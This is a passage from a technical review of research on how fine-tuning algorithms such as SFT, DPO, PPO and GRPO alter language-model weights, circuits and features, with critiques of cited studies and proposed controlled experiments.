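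As a stronger test, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting point but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models scored higher than the fully trained ones, so changing the other weights was evidently unnecessary. With DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 41.9 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for full training. With PRIME, the score on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent.

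They also report that the two DPO models had the same value for 94.0 per cent of their weights. Much of this match was guaranteed, because the researchers froze the weights that had not changed in the original run. If that run changed the same share of weights as in the published Tülu model, the 6 per cent that differed are about a third of the weights that training changed. Every weight matched under a tolerance ten times looser, but a looser tolerance also makes a trained model look more like an untrained one. The experiment shows that training can succeed by changing only this set of weights, but not that it needs this set or that each weight in it has a fixed role.

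### What rounding hides

Many of the "unchanged" weights may have received updates too small to alter their stored values. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to the format in which developers store models. Most use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only once its updates add up to about 0.00006. Zhu and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is roughly the most that the usual optimiser, Adam, moves a weight in one step. A weight near 0.02 would therefore need about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed, compared with about 8 for a weight near 0.002 and about 490 for one near 0.2.

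Whether those 60 steps add up depends on the training software. Most programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights and round it to bfloat16 only to run the model. The steps accumulate in the master copy, and after another one or two the bfloat16 weight changes. A program that updates the bfloat16 weights directly rounds away each step separately, so the weight may never change. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updating bfloat16 weights directly requires a higher learning rate to compensate.

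Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the effect at each step while training five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO and a reward for correctness and formatting. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) similarly describes 32-bit updates that are nearly dense but change only about 1 per cent of the bfloat16 values. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred from PRIME's checkpoints that some 70 per cent of the weights were never updated during training. Stored checkpoints can't show this, because they look the same whether a weight received no update or many small ones.

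Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation by raising the learning rate, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues had found much the same with 32-bit storage in *RL's Razor*. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to remain stable, and their own runs became unstable above about 0.000005. Some of the contrast between sparse reinforcement learning and dense SFT may therefore come from the learning rate and have little to do with what the model learned.

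The definition of "unchanged" also matters. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. This rule misses changes to very small weights, such as a doubling from 0.000001 to 0.000002. Their appendix gives results for stricter rules.

| Model and algorithm | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
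|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

KTO, in the first row, is related to DPO but learns from unpaired replies labelled good or bad. It seems to change far less than GRPO under the looser rule, but the two change similar amounts under the stricter one, so comparing algorithms on the headline figures would be a mistake.

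Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical before and after training. Across models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of training remains under this rule, though the range for RLVR is very wide. The lowest RLVR figures came from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found that sparsity falls as PPO training continues, so sparse updates may partly reflect short training runs.

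Rounding weakens the evidence from rank too. If training adds a rank-1 change to a matrix and the software then rounds each entry, the difference between the stored matrices can have nearly full rank, because rounding pushes some entries up and others down in an irregular pattern. Zhu and colleagues also cite a report that training with LoRA, a method that restricts each update to a low rank, can match full reinforcement learning even at rank 1. This suggests that full-rank updates, where they occur, are not always necessary.

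The sparsity is still real, because the deployed model computes with the rounded weights, and a change that exists only in the master copy has no effect on its replies. But rounding undermines the idea that training selected a subnetwork and left the other weights unchanged.

### Why the same weights keep changing

Zhu and colleagues consider it more important that different training runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five RLVR models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. For pairs of runs, they divided the number of weights in one middle layer that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

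They call their explanation the Three-Gate Theory. On-policy training keeps the KL divergence of each step small, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained network then steers the update away from its principal directions, where a weight matrix amplifies its input most. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, so an update concentrated in certain weights looks sparse.

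In line with the theory, RLVR barely rotated these directions or changed the amplification along them, whereas SFT did both. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in a Llama 3 8B model tuned on preferences with DPO, so it is not unique to verifiable rewards. But their own mathematics shows that any sufficiently small update will leave strong directions almost in place. In one comparison they matched RLVR and SFT on mathematics performance, though SFT may still have made larger updates. Matching the models on update size would better show whether RLVR avoids principal directions or just changes the weights less.

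Rounding could also account for some of the overlap between runs, because it lets small weights change more easily than large ones. As an invented example, suppose that each weight in the smaller half has a 65 per cent chance of changing in any run, and each weight in the larger half has a 9 per cent chance. Each run then changes 37 per cent of the weights. If the runs are otherwise independent, 58 per cent of the weights that change in one will also change in another, close to the 60.5 per cent that Mukherjee and colleagues observed with different seeds. Zhu and colleagues found that updates favoured small weights more than chance would predict.

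To test the role of the network's structure, they rotated the internal coordinates of two layers in a 4-billion-parameter model. This changed the numbers in the weight matrices but not the model's outputs. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers and stayed high elsewhere. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from the pretrained weights, but it does not separate the theory from the simpler explanation, because rotation also changes which entries are small.

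Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, give another reason why different rewards might change the same weights. For each weight i, they consider how sensitive the model's own replies are to it:

F_i = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)²]

This quantity, the diagonal Fisher information, involves no reward. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the expected gradient for a weight is the average of that derivative multiplied by the reward's distance from its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the gradient's size:

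|g_i| ≤ (typical distance of the reward from its mean) · √F_i

If a model earns a reward of 1 on half of its attempts at each problem and 0 on the rest, the reward's typical distance from its average is 0.5, so no weight's gradient can exceed 0.5√F_i. A weight that barely affects the probabilities of the replies gets a small gradient, whichever replies are rewarded. For example, a weight that makes "tea" and "coffee" more likely by the same factor after "She drank a cup of" hardly affects the choice between them.

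Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics. Before training, 47.4 per cent of the weights in the top 1 per cent by gradient were also in the top 1 per cent by Fisher information. Training only the 0.1 per cent of weights with the highest Fisher information achieved 85 per cent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 per cent achieved almost all of it.

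The researchers forced training to find a solution within 0.1 per cent of this model, or about 1.7 million weights. That seems few enough to make a small mechanism identifiable, but ordinary training may find a different solution, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the useful subset need not be unique. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that different subsets can work. After 320 steps, their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks with full training, 55.4 per cent when they trained only the half of the weights outside the principal set, and 55.3 per cent when they trained a random 74 per cent. As with the interchangeable circuits in the XOR networks, finding a sufficient set of weights does not identify the set that the original model uses. And if the location of the changes depends largely on the pretrained network, it reveals little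 about which behaviour the reward taught.

### Which attention heads survive

Comparing circuits avoids some of these problems because it starts from a behaviour. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. They compared SFT with a variant of GRPO whose reward was based on whether each answer was right, not on human preferences. SFT taught the model the new task faster but damaged its earlier abilities more.

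To find circuits, they gave each attention head a number m between 0 and 1 and mixed its output on one chemistry question with its output on an altered version:

mixed output = (1 − m) · original + m · altered

They then trained these numbers to make the model give the altered question's answer, penalizing their sum to limit how many heads were selected. The method is a form of activation patching that searches for the heads to patch.

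In the original model, the circuit contained 297 of 576 heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads, including 52 per cent of those in the original circuit, while the reinforcement-learning model's circuit had about 296, including 68 per cent. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than SFT, which may help explain why it causes less forgetting.

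The researchers give no chance level, but it can be calculated from the circuit sizes. A random selection of 265 heads would keep 46 per cent of the original circuit, and a random selection of 296 would keep 51 per cent. SFT therefore kept about 18 more heads than expected by chance, and reinforcement learning about 49 more. Circuit size accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between them, so a difference remains. The researchers also don't report how much two circuits extracted from the original model would overlap. Mahale's results for GPT-2 suggest that this overlap could be well below 100 per cent.

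The order of training also makes the word "preserves" doubtful. According to the methods section, the researchers trained the SFT model first and then continued training it with reinforcement learning. If they produced these results that way, reinforcement learning must have brought back heads that SFT had removed from the circuit, and the experiment does not compare two separate ways of training the original model. Yet when they describe how the circuits changed over time, both methods start from complete overlap with the original. After two passes through the data, the overlap was 59.0 per cent for SFT and 72.5 per cent for reinforcement learning, up from 69.8 per cent for reinforcement learning after the first pass.

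The reinforcement-learning model also had the larger KL divergence from the original, even though it forgot less. Its extra stage of training may explain the larger divergence, but the result is still a reason not to assume that similar output probabilities mean similar circuits. The heads came from chemistry questions, which are close to the new task, so explaining why SFT damaged other abilities would require extracting circuits for those abilities.

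*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also found extensive changes after SFT, this time on written mathematical reasoning. Many heads joined the circuit in the middle and later layers, and most remained until the end of training. Ablating about ten of them sharply reduced performance on every benchmark, often almost to zero. The trained model clearly depended on these heads, but such a broad drop makes it hard to tell what each one contributed.

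### One layer or all of them

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of replies from a dataset of human preferences. He copied one layer's activations at a time from the tuned model into the base model, then measured how much this increased the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, which seems incompatible with updates in every layer.

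Chaudhury also used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Of the 16 layers, only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, −0.18. This is weak evidence that layer 8 is special. The residual stream carries information forward, so distances at neighbouring layers probably rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several such predictors and drops the rest. The negative sign is also awkward, because it means a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain.

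A harder problem is that the patching results may exaggerate the difference between the models. If each patch replaced the whole residual stream, a patch at the last layer would leave the base model almost nothing to compute, so its probabilities should nearly match the tuned model's. Chaudhury found little effect in the late layers, which would then mean that the models differ little on this measure. The large effect in the middle layers may arise because the base model's later layers respond badly to activations from another network. The average gain at layer 9 was about 160 units of log-probability. If the measure adds up log-probabilities over whole replies, as its formula implies, damage that makes every token less likely would favour the preferred reply whenever it was shorter. Dividing by the number of tokens would help to rule this out.

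Even if the localisation is real, it doesn't contradict the findings about weights. A patch at layer 8 carries the combined effect of every change in the layers before it. Small updates across those layers could add up to one shift in the residual stream, as they did in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 model, and patching that stream would make the effect look concentrated. The findings about rank are compatible too. Chaudhury found that four components of the tuned activations at layer 9 produced as large a gain as the full activations. Those components affect the choice between two replies, whereas the rank of a weight update reflects the changes it could make across all inputs.

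The studies also differ in what they can attribute to preference tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues compared checkpoints from just before and just after a training stage. Chaudhury compared a base model with a finished assistant. He describes the assistant as the product of supervised fine-tuning in his methods section but labels it as DPO in one of his figures, so his result could reflect either method.

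Transplanting weights instead of activations would test the disagreement directly. Starting from an SFT checkpoint, a researcher could replace one layer's weights at a time with the DPO model's and measure how far the model's preferences move. A second test would do the reverse, restoring the SFT weights in the DPO model one layer at a time. If the learned change is in layer 8, that layer's weights should transfer most of it in the first test and remove most of it in the second. If the change is spread across the network, no single layer should do either.

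## What the choice of algorithm adds

Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse updates with all seven algorithms they examined, so sparsity is weak evidence of which algorithm produced an update. SFT, PPO, GRPO and DPO are also mathematically similar, because they all build their updates from the same kind of term. They differ in which replies they use, how much weight each reply gets, and what limits the size of a step.

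### Four algorithms in one formula

For a prompt x and a reply y, the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the reply's log-probability fastest. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, a different team from the one that studied Fisher information, write the common training methods as weighted averages of such gradients. Slightly simplified, their formula is

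update = E[c · ∇ log π(y|x)]

A positive coefficient c makes the reply more probable, and a negative one less probable. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so an algorithm can also give each token its own coefficient.

In SFT, the replies come from a fixed set of demonstrations and every coefficient is 1. PPO learns on-policy and gives each token the coefficient

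c = (π/π_old) · A

The advantage A estimates how much better the token turned out than the value network predicted. The ratio π/π_old is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, so it starts at 1 for each batch. The coefficient drops to zero if A is positive and the ratio rises above the upper clipping limit, or if A is negative and the ratio falls below the lower one.

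GRPO keeps this formula but calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If three of the four were right, each correct solution would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A correct solution gets three times the advantage when the policy solves the problem a quarter of the time as when it solves it three-quarters of the time.

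DPO learns from a fixed pair of replies. Let m be the margin by which the policy's implied reward favours the better one:

m = β log(π(better)/π_ref(better)) − β log(π(worse)/π_ref(worse))

The loss is −log σ(m), and differentiating it gives the better reply a coefficient of βσ(−m) and the worse one −βσ(−m). At the start of training m is zero, so with β = 0.1 the coefficients are 0.05 and −0.05. After the better reply has doubled in probability and the worse one has halved, the coefficients are still about 0.047 and −0.047. With β = 1, the same change would shrink them from 0.5 and −0.5 to 0.2 and −0.2.

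DPO never uses the size of a reward, so a pair with an excellent reply and a terrible one starts with the same gradient coefficients as a pair that is almost tied. The loss also depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls by a larger factor.

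| Algorithm | Replies | Coefficient | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Fixed demonstrations | 1 | None built in |
| PPO | Recent samples from the policy | Ratio × estimated advantage | Clipping, usually a KL penalty |
| GRPO | Groups of recent samples | Ratio × advantage within the group | Clipping, sometimes a KL penalty |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | βσ(−m) and −βσ(−m) | Coefficients shrink as m grows |

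The term "KL penalty" is used for two different restraints. Su and colleagues describe a version of PPO that penalises divergence from the policy before the latest update, which limits each step much as clipping does. The penalty in RLHF measures divergence from the reference model and limits the total drift. In the version of GRPO that Zhang and colleagues give, this RLHF penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to a token's coefficient. It lowers the coefficient by 0.5β if the token's probability has doubled relative to the reference model, and raises it by β if the probability has halved.

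In on-policy training, where the replies come from the policy itself, the direction of the average update depends entirely on the coefficients. Suppose a policy answers "tea" 60 per cent of the time and "coffee" 40 per cent, and someone trains it on its own answers with every coefficient set to 1. Each "coffee" sample pushes the policy toward "coffee" 1.5 times as hard as each "tea" sample pushes it toward "tea", because "coffee" is less probable. This exactly offsets the lower frequency of "coffee", so the average update is zero. SFT moves the model even though every coefficient is 1, because the demonstrations differ from what the model would have written.

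Adding the same constant to every coefficient for a prompt therefore leaves the average on-policy update unchanged. In the mathematics example, coefficients of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would push the policy in the same average direction as 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, but less strongly. Negative coefficients make on-policy training less noisy, but the policy would learn to avoid wrong answers without them, because raising the probability of right answers lowers the probability of wrong ones.

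### Whose replies the model learns from

Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's earlier abilities less than SFT did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) investigated which part of the algorithm accounts for this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO rewarded correct answers and used no KL penalty. Because the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. GRPO improved the model on the new task while preserving nearly all of its performance on six general benchmarks, whereas SFT reached similar accuracy only by making the model worse on those benchmarks.

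Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on the policy's own replies and gives some of them negative coefficients. To separate the effects of these differences, Shenfeld and colleagues added two algorithms to the chemistry experiment. 1–0 Reinforce samples replies from the current policy and gives correct ones a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones 0. SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, learns from fixed pairs. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. They conclude that learning from the model's own replies, rather than from negative examples, protects its abilities.

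GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce push the policy in the same average direction for a given prompt, so the first half of that comparison was almost certain to come out as it did and was not a strong test of negative examples. SimPO's result is more informative, but SimPO differs from GRPO in both its loss and the source of its wrong replies, which came from another model. Training SimPO on pairs that the policy had just written would show which difference was responsible.

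Training a model on its own replies can keep it closer to where it started than training it on an SFT dataset. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in one wording 30 per cent of the time, a correct answer in a second wording 10 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Training it only on its own correct samples moves it towards using the first wording 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent. A policy with those proportions has a KL divergence from the original of log 2.5, or 0.92, the lowest possible for any policy that is always right. If an SFT dataset uses only the second wording, the model ends up just as accurate but at a divergence of log 10, or 2.30.

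Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest perfect policy. Their proof assumes that the set of available policies is convex, meaning that a mixture of any two is also available. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this assumption.

If forgetting depends more on how far training moves a model than on the algorithm, SFT on suitable data should do as well as reinforcement learning. In one test, a small image classifier had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The classifier forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when it was trained on the correct labels closest to its original probabilities. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. In these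 experiments, the update rule mattered much less than the data it was applied to.

KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across the classifier runs and 71 per cent for the language models. Measures of how far the classifier's weights or activations had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. This suggests that the overall size of an internal change may be a poor guide to the effect of training. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities.

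Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and measured its performance on the other tasks, including two safety tests. The replies used for SFT came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the change for Llama 3.1 8B on the trained task, followed by the average change on the others, in percentage points.

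| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE is an older on-policy algorithm that uses the reward itself as the coefficient. It learned Countdown far more slowly than GRPO but did no more harm to performance on the other tasks, so GRPO's way of computing advantages seems to affect how much the model learns more than how much it forgets. Removing GRPO's KL penalty for drift also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty was mostly unnecessary for avoiding forgetting, at least over the length of these runs.

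The replies don't have to be regenerated at every step to limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues had each model write answers before training, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. This training starts in the same average direction as REINFORCE, but the dataset goes out of date as the policy changes, and the models still forgot a good deal. When two Qwen models instead wrote new answers at the start of every pass, SFT was at least about as accurate as ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Training can therefore be more or less on-policy, and a label such as SFT or DPO doesn't tell us how on-policy it is.

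The two teams agree that training on a model's own replies helps, but they explain it differently. Chen and colleagues report that divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. They offer a simulation in which one bell curve represents the old ability and another represents the new one. When the model could represent only one curve, on-policy training removed 0.70 of the overlap with the old ability, slightly more than the 0.64 that imitation removed. When the model had two curves, on-policy training moved the spare one and left the other largely intact, while imitation reduced the overlap by 0.12.

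The simulation suggests that on-policy training preserves old abilities only if the network can represent the new one separately. Interpretability researchers could test this by checking whether the new ability relies on components that the old ones don't use. Neither team ran this test, and both trained their language models with checkable rewards, not human preferences.

### Stronger and more varied internal activity

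Zhang and colleagues looked inside models for the effects of on-policy training. They treated a transformer as a graph in which every attention block and MLP sends its output to all later ones. For each connection, they estimated how much the loss would change if they removed it:

importance = −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

Here O is the output of the earlier component, ∇_H L is the gradient of the loss at the later component's input, and the brackets denote a dot product. The loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the first part of its own solution to a mathematics problem. The formula approximates the effect of ablation, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for all connections. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that a model had solved both before and after training, with solutions of similar length.

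One study compared four pairs of public models with about 7 billion parameters. In three pairs, the developers had used PPO or GRPO, which the researchers call online reinforcement learning. These models generally had stronger connections after training, and importance was less concentrated in a few of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers analysed roughly the first tenth of an average solution. The average connection strength rose by 5 per cent in DeepSeekMath, 12 per cent in a Mistral model and 15 per cent in a distilled Qwen model. It did not change in the fourth pair, a Qwen2.5 model trained with DPO.

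The contrast was weaker for diversity, measured as the entropy of the connection strengths. On the same stretch of the GSM8K solutions, entropy rose by 53 to 77 per cent after PPO or GRPO and by 10 per cent after DPO. On college mathematics, it fell after DPO at three of the four solution lengths tested. But DPO consistently reduced the dominance of the strongest connections, as the other algorithms usually did.

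Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. They argue that a policy that explores many solutions has to engage circuits that were inactive after SFT, whereas DPO trains on only two replies per prompt, both of which may be out of date. This fits the results on forgetting, but only one of the four pairs used DPO, and that pair also differed from the others in its starting model and training data. A Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO from the same checkpoint might have shown no increase either. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature during online training and found changes in the direction they expected. This is better evidence that sampling matters, but not that it explains the DPO result.

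The measurements do not fully support the dormant-circuit interpretation. An average can rise because more connections become active or because active ones become stronger. It can also rise because the model's confidence in its own text has changed, since the gradient of the loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns. Researchers could ablate the connections that grew most, in both the original and the trained model, to see whether the model had started to rely on them.

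### Six algorithms on three models

Sinha and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with PPO, GRPO, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, whose loss is the SFT loss plus a penalty on rejected replies. All the data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of replies with preferences supplied by AI. For each trained model, they took the difference between activations on preferred and rejected replies, and trained a probe to tell which of the two had been subtracted from the other. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy at each model's best layer.

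| Training | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

KTO and GRPO sharpened the distinction between preferred and rejected replies in all three models. DPO and ORPO blurred it in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM, and PPO and SimPO left it almost unchanged. Some of these differences are too large to dismiss as noise in the probe, which used 10,000 pairs, but whether the algorithms caused them is much less certain.

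The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures what a further, light round of preference training adds. That round applied rank-16 LoRA only to the attention matrices. The MLP weights could not change, which ruled out any mechanism that works by altering them, such as the offset in GPT-2.

Scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks graded by another language model, also barely moved under most of the algorithms. PPO took Llama from 6.33 to 6.23, and KTO took it to 6.31. PPO may have left the probe unchanged because it had hardly changed the model, in which case little can be inferred from the result about what PPO does in a full training run. ORPO, by contrast, reduced Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41. Its learning rate was ten times DPO's, so the blurring may be a result of damage to the model.

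The data differed as well. DPO and SimPO used one version of UltraFeedback, PPO and GRPO another, and KTO a third, made up of unpaired replies. The appendix suggests that each probe used the version its algorithm had been trained on. If so, KTO's probe may just have had easier examples. The data can't explain why GRPO and PPO differ, since they used the same version, but their training setups weren't the same. Only PPO had a KL penalty, and only GRPO's listed settings include a length penalty and weights for preferred and rejected replies, so the two may not have been trained on the same reward.

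Sinha and colleagues explain KTO's result by its loss aversion, which penalises a bad reply more than it rewards a good one. But they set the weights for good and bad replies both to 1. They say DPO and ORPO blur the distinction because these algorithms use pairwise differences in log-probability as a signal on their own, instead of as part of repeated policy improvement. They mistakenly class SimPO with PPO as repeated policy improvement. SimPO learns from fixed pairs just as DPO does, which is why Shenfeld and colleagues chose it as their offline algorithm. DPO and SimPO had the same data and learning rate here, yet only DPO blurred the distinction, so learning from fixed pairs can't be a sufficient explanation.

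The sparse-autoencoder results are harder still to use. According to both the methods section and the appendix, each autoencoder had 4,096 features and trained on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048. That is about 98 steps, so training would have ended before the learning rate finished its 100-step warm-up. The analysed features are numbered 15,132, 6,910 and 10,154, which is impossible with only 4,096 features. The researchers may have used a larger dictionary and reported the wrong size, but then the other reported settings are in doubt too. They also chose each feature mainly because it had the highest average activation in the original model, which isn't evidence that it is related to preferences.

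Their crosscoders, which supply the evidence that DPO rotates features and ORPO weakens them, have three problems:

- **Few working features.** Between 94 and 97 per cent of the features were dead, meaning that they never became active.
- **Loose and uneven cut-offs.** In all but one comparison, a feature counted as specific to the trained model if that model had more than half of the total decoder length. A feature with decoders of length 1.00 before training and 1.02 after it would qualify. For ORPO on Llama, the cut-off was 78 per cent. Minder and colleagues had required the base decoder to be less than a fifth as long as the other.
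- **Different layers.** In Llama, the researchers examined KTO and ORPO around layers 24 and 25, and the other algorithms around layers 11 to 13. A difference between algorithms could be a difference between depths.

They also describe training the crosscoders on activations at the last token of the prompt. These activations can't depend on the reply, which comes later, so the features don't directly show how the model distinguishes a good reply from a bad one.

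Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests, so it is unclear whether the policies use the sharper distinction when they generate text. The most dependable finding is probably that DPO's effect varies between models. It lowered the probe's accuracy by about four points in Llama and Qwen but left it unchanged in SmolLM, so DPO may not have a single effect on representations.

### An experiment that would isolate the algorithm

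A better experiment would start from one SFT checkpoint with no preference training, and use one set of prompts and one reward model fitted to human judgements. Six training methods would cover the main possibilities: PPO, GRPO, and two versions each of DPO and SFT. One version of each would train on replies from the starting checkpoint, and the other on replies from the policy a few steps earlier. The reward model would choose the better and worse replies for DPO and the best of several for SFT. All six methods would update the same weights at the same numerical precision.

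The researchers would save checkpoints often and record each one's average reward on held-out prompts and KL divergence from the starting model. They could then compare the internals of a PPO model and a DPO model that had gained the same reward at the same divergence, adjusting β or the learning rate to produce such a pair. Without this matching, an apparent effect of the algorithm might only reflect one model having trained for longer. But if on-policy training preserves a circuit by keeping divergence low, comparing models at equal divergence would hide that effect. The researchers should therefore also report the unmatched comparison, and treat the difference between the two results as the part of the effect associated with divergence.

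Each version would need several random seeds, perhaps five, for a total of 30 main runs. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of 3-billion-parameter models, so this is feasible at a similar scale. Suppose that ablating a direction found in one PPO model removes 70 per cent of refusals in other PPO models. If ablating it removes 68 per cent in the DPO models, there is little sign that the algorithm matters to this mechanism. If it removes only 30 per cent, and the same happens for directions found in the other PPO runs, the algorithm probably matters.

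Comparing the two versions of DPO would show how much of such a gap comes from the source of the replies. If both versions differ from PPO in the same way, the coefficients or the limits on each step are more likely causes. Removing PPO's clipping and KL penalty one at a time would help separate these two causes.

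## Whether training builds new features or makes existing ones fire more often

Suppose a well-controlled comparison showed that PPO had strengthened a model's refusals. PPO might have given the model a new feature for danger, or it might have made an existing feature fire on more requests. People would describe either change as learning something new, but each requires different evidence.

### Three meanings of "new"

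A new direction is one that carried no usable information before training. A residual stream of 1,536 numbers contains the same directions throughout, but training can change whether the activations along a direction vary with something in the text, and whether later layers respond to it.

A new combination joins parts that the model already had. For example, a base model might have one feature for dangerous requests and another that leads to an apology, with no connection between them. Training could add one by changing some weights in one MLP. A dictionary of the model's features would have the same entries before and after training, even though the refusal mechanism was new.

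An existing mechanism has a new use when it operates where it previously didn't. For example, a base model may already refuse requests about explosives. If training lowers its threshold for refusing, it can start refusing requests about poisons too, without any new features or connections.

Ruling out a new direction therefore leaves the other two possibilities open. If the same features fire more often after training, something earlier in the network must be causing the increase, possibly a connection that training built. To test this, researchers would have to cut the suspected connection in both the original and trained models. If cutting it has an effect only in the trained model, training probably built or strengthened it.

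### One dictionary for every checkpoint

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a single set of features through training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on mathematics with GRPO, and saved 13 checkpoints between step 0 and step 600. They then trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on pooled activations from all 13, so that a given feature number refers to the same direction at every checkpoint. They call this method Fixed-SAE Track. For each activation vector, the autoencoder keeps the 32 strongest of its 12,288 features and sets the rest to zero.

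They define the drift of feature f as the change in its average strength over a set of prompts:

Δ_f = ā_f(T) − ā_f(0)

Here ā_f(0) is the average before training and ā_f(T) is the average at the last checkpoint. A feature's average can rise because the feature fires on more prompts or fires more strongly on the same ones, so the researchers also recorded how often each feature fired.

About ten features accounted for most of the change. The ones that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of each new step in a solution. The ones that weakened respond to the things a problem is about, their units, and connecting phrases. In the 28-layer model, the largest drift was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. Elsewhere the researchers report drifts of up to 0.81 for layer 27, apparently on another scale, so the smaller figures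 are only useful for comparing layers.

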